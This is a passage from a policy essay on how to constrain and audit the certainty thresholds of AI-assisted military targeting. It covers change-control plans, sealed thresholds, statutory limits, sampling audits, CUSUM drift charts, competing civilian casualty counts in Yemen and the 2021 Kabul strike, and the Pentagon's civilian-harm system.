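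Changing the burden of proof can also change the standard. Suppose operators make 2 false positives in 100 test cases and the program makes 5. Chance could easily produce that difference, so an official could report "no significant difference" and approve the program, even though it may be two or three times worse. "Does not exceed" should mean that the developer has shown the program is no worse than the operators, within a margin set beforehand. For rare errors, showing this takes thousands of cases.

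### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A rule that forbade every change would soon be useless for software that engineers have to retrain. In the US, a 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device should describe the specific changes, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact. The protocol covers the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the program, and how it will release the update. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the plan can't be used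 to give the device a different purpose.

For a hypothetical program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals, provided that each version still catches at least 95% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients in a test set that the engineers never see. To release a version that catches more strokes but wrongly flags 14% of healthy patients, the manufacturer would have to return to the regulator and argue for the new trade-off. This separates improving the classifier from changing the balance between missed strokes and false alarms, a distinction that unannounced changes to a cut-off tend to blur.

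A targeting agency could use a similar plan. Engineers could retrain the program on new imagery, provided the new version passes the same sealed test in each region where it will be used. Only a named official could lower the cut-off, after seeing a fresh sample of the people the change would add. The plan would not let anyone widen the definition of a target. Commanders could raise the cut-off immediately, but the higher setting should also come up for review because it would miss some real targets.

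The comparison is limited because doctors can often establish later whether a patient had a stroke, and no adversary is trying to deceive the scanner. More importantly, the FDA does not make or use the devices it approves, and it can keep a device off the market. The Pentagon commissions its targeting systems, tests them and uses them in its own wars. If it also approved its own change plans, the plans would record what it intended to do but do little to restrain it.

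### When circumstances change

Commanders reasonably worry that a standard written in peacetime will be wrong in the next war. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, favours legislative oversight of targeting AI. But he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as the technology improves.

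A change plan answers most of Bender's worry, because better software can be approved by passing a test agreed in advance. It does not help when the stakes change but the software does not. For that case, an army can decide in advance what its wartime setting will be and what event will trigger it. Israel had something similar, a four-level scale of civilian deaths, but the army made the top level standard within hours of the October 2023 attack. A scale agreed in advance does not restrain anyone unless the rules also limit who may choose a level, for which targets and for how long.

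A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date, can limit how long a threshold setting lasts. If the clause applies to a looser setting, the stricter one returns unless someone acts, but a clause on the restriction itself removes that restriction by default.

Expiry dates stop working as a limit when officials renew by habit. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, first declared in 1979, every year for more than four decades. A renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as a fresh sample of flagged people checked by someone outside the targeting team. I would also cap the number of renewals officials at that level can grant, so that a long emergency eventually needs a decision from higher up.

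### Enemies who read the rules

Publishing a threshold can help the people it is meant to catch, but how much it helps depends on what the agency publishes. A militant who learns that the cut-off is 0.95 gains little if he doesn't know his own score or what raises it. The features behind the score are far more useful to him. If he learns that swapping phones raises his score, he can stop doing it. A casualty limit is the most dangerous number to reveal, because a commander who knows that his enemy will not risk more than ten civilian deaths has a reason to keep more than ten civilians near him.

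These differences support keeping features and casualty limits secret. They are a weak argument for hiding the error measure, the test or the name of the official who may change the rule, all of which an agency can publish while keeping the rest secret.

To seal a threshold, the agency writes it in a dated document, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a cryptographic hash function. This produces a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character. The agency publishes the fingerprint and gives the document to a court or inspector. Without the random number, an outsider could try every plausible threshold until one produced the published fingerprint. When the document is opened years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the text is unchanged.

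An agency could cheat by sealing several thresholds and later opening the most convenient one. To prevent this, the court or inspector should accept only one document for each program and period, and number any replacement. Even then, a seal proves only what the written threshold was, not that anyone followed it. The public also can't object to a bad threshold until the document is opened, so the court or inspector needs the power to object immediately. The opening date should not depend on the agency's consent, as the public saw Trump's 2017 rules only after a court order.

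### A promise the next president can cancel

A president's rules can't bind a successor, as Trump's repeal of Biden's strike rules showed, and a future defence secretary could rewrite Directive 3000.09 just as easily. Executive policies are therefore arguably not commitments, but they can still restrain officials below the president, who are the most likely to change a setting quietly.

A statute is harder to undo. Congress could set a minimum level of certainty for planned strikes and let presidents demand more. Under such a law, the reversals between 2013 and 2025 could not have lowered the threshold below that minimum. Legislators would probably set the minimum low to allow for cases they hadn't imagined, and commanders might then treat it as the normal standard. Congress could avoid choosing a number by instead specifying who may loosen the threshold, what evidence that person needs,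 how soon the decision lapses and which committees must be told beforehand.

The Coons and Reed bill would exempt weapons that the defence secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object after being notified. An exemption could therefore take effect because Congress did nothing. If objecting requires a law, the president could also veto the objection. Requiring Congress to vote for an exemption would mean that inaction blocked it, but the process would be slow, as the Senate's trouble in even taking up this year's defence bill shows.

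Enforcement is the weakest part of a statutory limit. The families of people killed abroad would struggle to get a court to hear their case, as the journalist Ahmad Zaidan did. Congress can partly avoid relying on the courts by controlling money. If it barred spending on any targeting program without a current test result, budget officials would have their own legal reason to refuse payment, whatever the commanders wanted.

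Executive-branch lawyers would still interpret the statute's exceptions, possibly in secret, as they have done with the boat strikes. If the statute exempts self-defence strikes from the threshold, that exception could end up covering most strikes, as happened in Somalia under Biden. Congress could require the Pentagon to report how many strikes it makes under each exception. It could also make any exception lapse if it accounts for more than, say, a fifth of strikes in a year, unless Congress votes to keep it.

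## Auditing a threshold in use

A law or a sealed document can set the threshold an agency should apply. An auditor can find out which threshold the agency actually applies only by reconstructing individual decisions, which requires records that staff made at the time of each decision.

### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of the program | Whether a score of 0.9 still corresponds to the same probability |
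| Score | How weak the weakest approved case was |
| Cut-off in force that day | Whether staff approved anyone who scored below it |
| Who changed the cut-off, when and why | Whether the change had authority and evidence behind it |
| Review time | Whether reviewers had long enough to notice a mistake |
| Overrides | How often reviewers rejected the program's choices or added names of their own |
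| Outcome | Whether the person really was a target, and so whether the scores are calibrated |

The records are most useful together. One Israeli officer said that his team accepted lower Lavender ratings on days when it was short of targets. An inspector with the scores and dates could check for this by comparing each day's lowest approved rating with the number of names available, without knowing who the people were.

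Software can log most of this, but people have to supply the reason for a change and the outcome. Staff should be able to add to the log but not edit it. The log should preserve the images and reports that the reviewer saw, because if someone later corrects the database, it will no longer contain the error that misled the reviewer.

### Checking 400 cases out of 10,000

Suppose an agency flagged 10,000 people last year. An auditor draws 400 of them at random, investigates each one and finds that 40 were not targets. The estimated share of flagged cases that are wrong, *q*, is 40/400, or 10%. For a sample of *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is about

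1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400) ≈ 0.03

The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, which means that the agency wrongly flagged between 700 and 1,300 people.

The margin depends almost entirely on sample size. If the agency had flagged 100,000 people, the same 400 checks would still give a range of 7% to 13%, or 7,000 to 13,000 people. Halving the margin would take about 1,600 checks.

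The formula is valid only if the auditor chose the cases at random and settled every one. If the agency picks the files, the result could make the classifier look far more accurate than it is. If 60 of the 400 files contain too little evidence to decide, the auditor should report that between 10% and 25% of the sample was wrong, rather than drop the 60.

The sample is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely among people who only just made the list. If 1,000 of the 10,000 scored just above the cut-off, the sample would include only about 40 of them. Finding 12 mistakes among those 40 would put the group's error rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. The auditor needs a separate, larger sample from that group to judge the cut-off.

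### Looking for misses

Everyone in the auditor's sample was flagged, so none of them can be a miss. To estimate misses, the auditor also has to sample people the agency did not flag.

Suppose the agency screened a million people and missed 1,000 real targets among the 990,000 it did not flag. A random sample of 400 unflagged people would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no targets. If the auditor found none, the upper bound on the share of targets among unflagged people would be 0.75%, or about 7,400 missed targets. Since the flagged list contains about 9,000 real targets, the auditor could conclude only that the program catches between 55% and 100% of targets.

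It helps to sample people who scored just below the cut-off, where misses are likely. If 5,000 people scored in that range, and 60 out of a sample of 400 prove to be targets, the agency missed about 750 people in that group. This check requires the agency to keep the scores of people it did not flag, and someone to investigate people against whom there is little evidence. But an auditor who sees only flagged cases can find reasons to raise a cut-off but never to lower it, which commanders could fairly call one-sided.

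### Catching a slow change

A yearly audit can easily miss slow drift. If the share of wrong flags rises from 10% to 13%, comparing two yearly samples of 400 flags would show a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would mean little on their own. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Suppose an auditor checks 100 flagged cases a month and expects 10 to be wrong. Each month the auditor adds the number of mistakes, *x*, to a running total, *S*, and subtracts 12, slightly more than expected, so that ordinary bad luck does not build up. The total never goes below zero:

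*S*(this month) = max(0, *S*(last month) + *x* − 12)

The auditor investigates when *S* reaches 10.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 100 cases | 11 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

The chart raises an alarm in month 10, although no single month is worrying by itself. Even with a true error rate of 10%, about one month in 25 would have 16 or more mistakes. With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm less than once a decade and take about eight months on average to detect a lasting rise to 13%. An auditor who instead waited for a single month with 19 or more mistakes would have false alarms about as rarely, but would take roughly a year and a half to detect the same rise.

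The expected figure of 10 has to stay fixed. An agency that reset it each year would repeat the mistake of the Challenger engineers.

The same method works on figures available immediately, such as average review time or the lowest score approved. In a war, those may be the only figures an auditor has, because nobody knows which flags were wrong.

### When the attacker does the counting

Mistaken strikes can be hard to recognise, because the dead may be in territory that the attacker cannot enter and most of the records belong to the force that fired. If investigators recognise only half of the mistakes in a sample, the 40 they find represent 80, and the true error rate is 20%, far outside the calculated range of 7% to 13%. A larger sample would narrow that range without correcting the undercount.

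There are several competing counts of civilian deaths from the American air campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement in spring 2025. The Department of War's report to Congress, *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, acknowledges 153 civilian deaths in three strikes. The two deadliest hit a port and a migrant detention centre, and Human Rights Watch (2026) wants both investigated as possible war crimes.

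Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) presents a count by Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group, for December 2023 to May 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the share of that count from President Trump's second term. The Airwars figure below comes from The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Turse gives the count by the Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group.

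| Who counted | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 | 243 |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 |
| Airwars | At least 224 | Not given |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 |

The official death toll is 64% to 74% of the independent ones. Part of the gap may exist because the Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026. If the official and independent counts match for the three large strikes, an average of four to six deaths in each of those 15 incidents would account for the whole difference.

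The official count also has a threshold, because staff record civilian deaths only if they judge it "more likely than not" that a US operation caused them. Suppose each of the 15 incidents had a 40% chance of having killed five civilians. The expected toll would be 30 deaths, but the official count would be zero. The rule could also inflate a total if many incidents barely met it, so the Pentagon should publish the doubtful cases separately.

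The US military and Airwars also relied on different evidence. US staff made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses for the three Yemen strikes, because the area was contested. Airwars used hundreds of open-source claims, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*. The Department of War argues that such information can be incomplete or inaccurate, and that outsiders lack its intelligence and planning data. Local investigators are more likely to know who lived at a strike site, although the military knows better where its bombs fell.

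The Pentagon excludes from its count civilians who it believes lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. Definitions matter even more in the boat strikes, where it counted no civilian deaths.

The official report's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured at the detention centre, but its text reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, because an official also gave Turse the figure of 68. If the text were right, the campaign's official death toll would drop to 132.

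Outside evidence can change the official count of civilian deaths. After civil society groups supplied new information, US Africa Command re-examined a 2018 strike near El Burr in Somalia, reviewing the footage with new methods and conducting more interviews. It concluded that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child it had already acknowledged. The boy is one of nine deaths from earlier years that the Pentagon newly acknowledged, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026). The other eight people died in a 2018 operation in Iraq, where investigators visited the site and interviewed witnesses.

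### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike destroyed a car in Kabul. Officials said it had stopped an Islamic State bomb attack, and cited secondary explosions as a sign that the car had carried explosives. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called it a "righteous strike".

New York Times reporters went to the house, spoke to relatives and colleagues of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, and obtained security-camera footage from his office. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and the footage showed him filling containers with water. Weapons experts who examined the scene for the newspaper found no evidence of a second large explosion. The Times published its findings on 10 September, and a week later the Pentagon admitted that the strike had been a mistake. It had killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them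 children, as Just Security recounts.

An auditor who looked only at review time might have approved of this strike, because operators had watched the car for about eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general later blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, and found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. Without the reporters, the military might have gone on recording Ahmadi as a correct hit, and anyone measuring the reliability of such surveillance would have counted his death as a success.

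But the Kabul strike was unusually easy for outsiders to check. Journalists could reach the house within days, the family could talk to them, and the victim's employer had a camera. The case proves that a confident official account can be completely wrong, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

### The American civilian-harm system

Reports of failed strikes in Afghanistan and Syria led the Pentagon to build a system for preventing and investigating civilian harm. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) describes two earlier reviews, one of a 2019 strike in Baghuz and one of the battle for Raqqa. Both found the department had no codified policy on preventing civilian harm or handling its aftermath.

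The August 2022 action plan contained 133 tasks to be finished by September 2025. According to Just Security, it put civilian-harm teams in the military's commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support them. The plan also called for a common database of incidents and for "red teams", whose members challenge a target's identification before a strike.

A Pentagon-wide instruction followed in December 2023. It requires commands to assess reports of harm and archive the results, and bars anyone directly involved in a strike from assessing it. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) add in *From Promise to Peril* that the military must release information on civilian harm every quarter.

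The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that staff had made real progress by February 2025 but had fully achieved none of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. That February, two senior officials separately proposed major cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision on the cuts by April 2026. In the meantime, the supervising committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs, all of which weakened the Pentagon's ability to detect drift.

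The Intercept reports that the center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that Central Command's civilian-harm team went from 10 to one. In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation arising from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran. The center has developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise, but that figure does not measure accuracy.

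The inspector general also found that the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top officers, had standardised the terms for confidence in its doctrine but had not set a standard for how much confidence positive identification requires. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terminology. Whether or not the plan asked for more, an auditor comparing two commands has no common level of certainty to check them against.

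Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy that meets set criteria, to run the center, and to report civilian deaths to Congress each year. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal the requirement for a center. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, says the department is complying with the law because it has named a senior official for civilian casualties and the center still has full-time staff. By that reading, a center with two employees might be enough. The inspector general disagrees with Colby because the law assigns specific work to both the official and the center.

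### Who could do the auditing

Inspectors general can read classified files and question serving officers, so they are the most natural auditors of a secret threshold. But policy officials refused to let the Pentagon's inspectors watch a meeting of the supervising committee or use the tool that tracked its progress. The inspectors cannot force the department to adopt their two recommendations, which remain unresolved. Inspectors can also lose their jobs, and Allam reports that the Trump administration has fired several.

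Congress can compel testimony and withhold money, but usually only with majority support. In May 2026 Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times (2026). Lawmakers demanded answers about a strike that killed five people at a wedding in the Iranian town of Kuhestak in a letter of 8 October released by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026). They also complained that the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab school. Thompson and colleagues mention a proposal to limit Hegseth's travel budget until he answers, which would put more pressure on him than another letter.

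Courts seldom rule on whether a particular strike was justified, but transparency lawsuits have produced some of the best evidence. The New York Times used one to obtain the military's video of the Kabul strike. Such lawsuits are slow and can only uncover records that were kept.

Outside investigators can identify the dead and establish that a strike was wrong, but without access to the score, the cut-off or the review time, they cannot tell whether anyone had lowered the threshold. The Independent and Airwars, for example, identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian killed in a series of strikes that officials acknowledged had used AI, according to Newswav.

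Inspectors and outside investigators could each catch what the other misses. An inspector general could draw a random sample of strikes and give the investigators only the places and dates. Before seeing the military's conclusions, the investigators would try to establish who died, and the inspectors would then compare their findings with the classified records. Some cases would stay unresolved, but the sample would not be limited to strikes that had already caused a scandal.

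### Incident reports and a stop rule

The pending defence bills would create some of the missing records. According to Just Security, a Senate provision would set up a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI, and a House provision would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions.

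Most of these proposals concern technical failures. Few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on a program, and they include little guidance on which records staff would need to reconstruct a decision. Lowering the cut-off on a slow day is not a malfunction, so a team that does it might have nothing to report. The agency also has to log ordinary cases, because it can't calculate a failure rate from a list of failures alone.

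In an opinion article for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". Under this rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to the AI system's suspension from comparable missions, an independent review, and a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. He compares this with software companies that stop releasing new features once failures exceed an agreed limit. The Red Cross has similarly recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

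An automatic pause is valuable because nobody has to volunteer to stop a campaign that seems to be going well. But if disasters trigger the pause, how often it happens depends on the size of the campaign as well as how careful it is. If one strike in 1,000 causes grave harm, a campaign of 13,500 strikes would trigger the rule about 13 times. A campaign of 126 strikes with five times the risk would have only about an even chance of triggering it at all. Slow drift might never cause an incident grave enough to trigger the rule, so an alarm on a CUSUM chart should also trigger a review.

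A stop rule also gives officers a reason not to find civilian harm, because they would lose a useful system if they found it. The rule therefore has to allow evidence from outside the military, with an independent reviewer judging whether it is credible. It would also need to specify what replaces the suspended program, because a suspension could increase civilian harm if commanders kept the same pace of strikes with fewer checks.

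### Secrecy and speed

Inspectors with security clearances can examine detailed audit records, such as the features behind a score, in secret. They can then publish only the number of cases checked, the error rate and whether anyone changed the threshold without authority. The secrecy is a response to military officers, who could object that the detailed records would be valuable to an enemy.

The objection about speed is more serious. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the zero casualty limit, doubts that a system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against an enemy such as China, given the pace and scale of the fighting. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* says its measures can be scaled up for high-intensity war.

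Deptula is probably right that staff could not investigate every strike in such a war, and checks on who died might have to wait until it ended. But logging takes almost no staff time, and an audit of 400 cases takes about the same amount of work whether there were 10,000 targets or 100,000. At eight hours a case, the audit would take 3,200 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. It would not delay any strike unless it found a problem.

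Some officers also think that not checking makes military operations less effective. Joint Staff and command officials told the inspector general that striking misidentified targets wastes munitions, and that cutting the civilian-harm staff makes failed strikes more likely.
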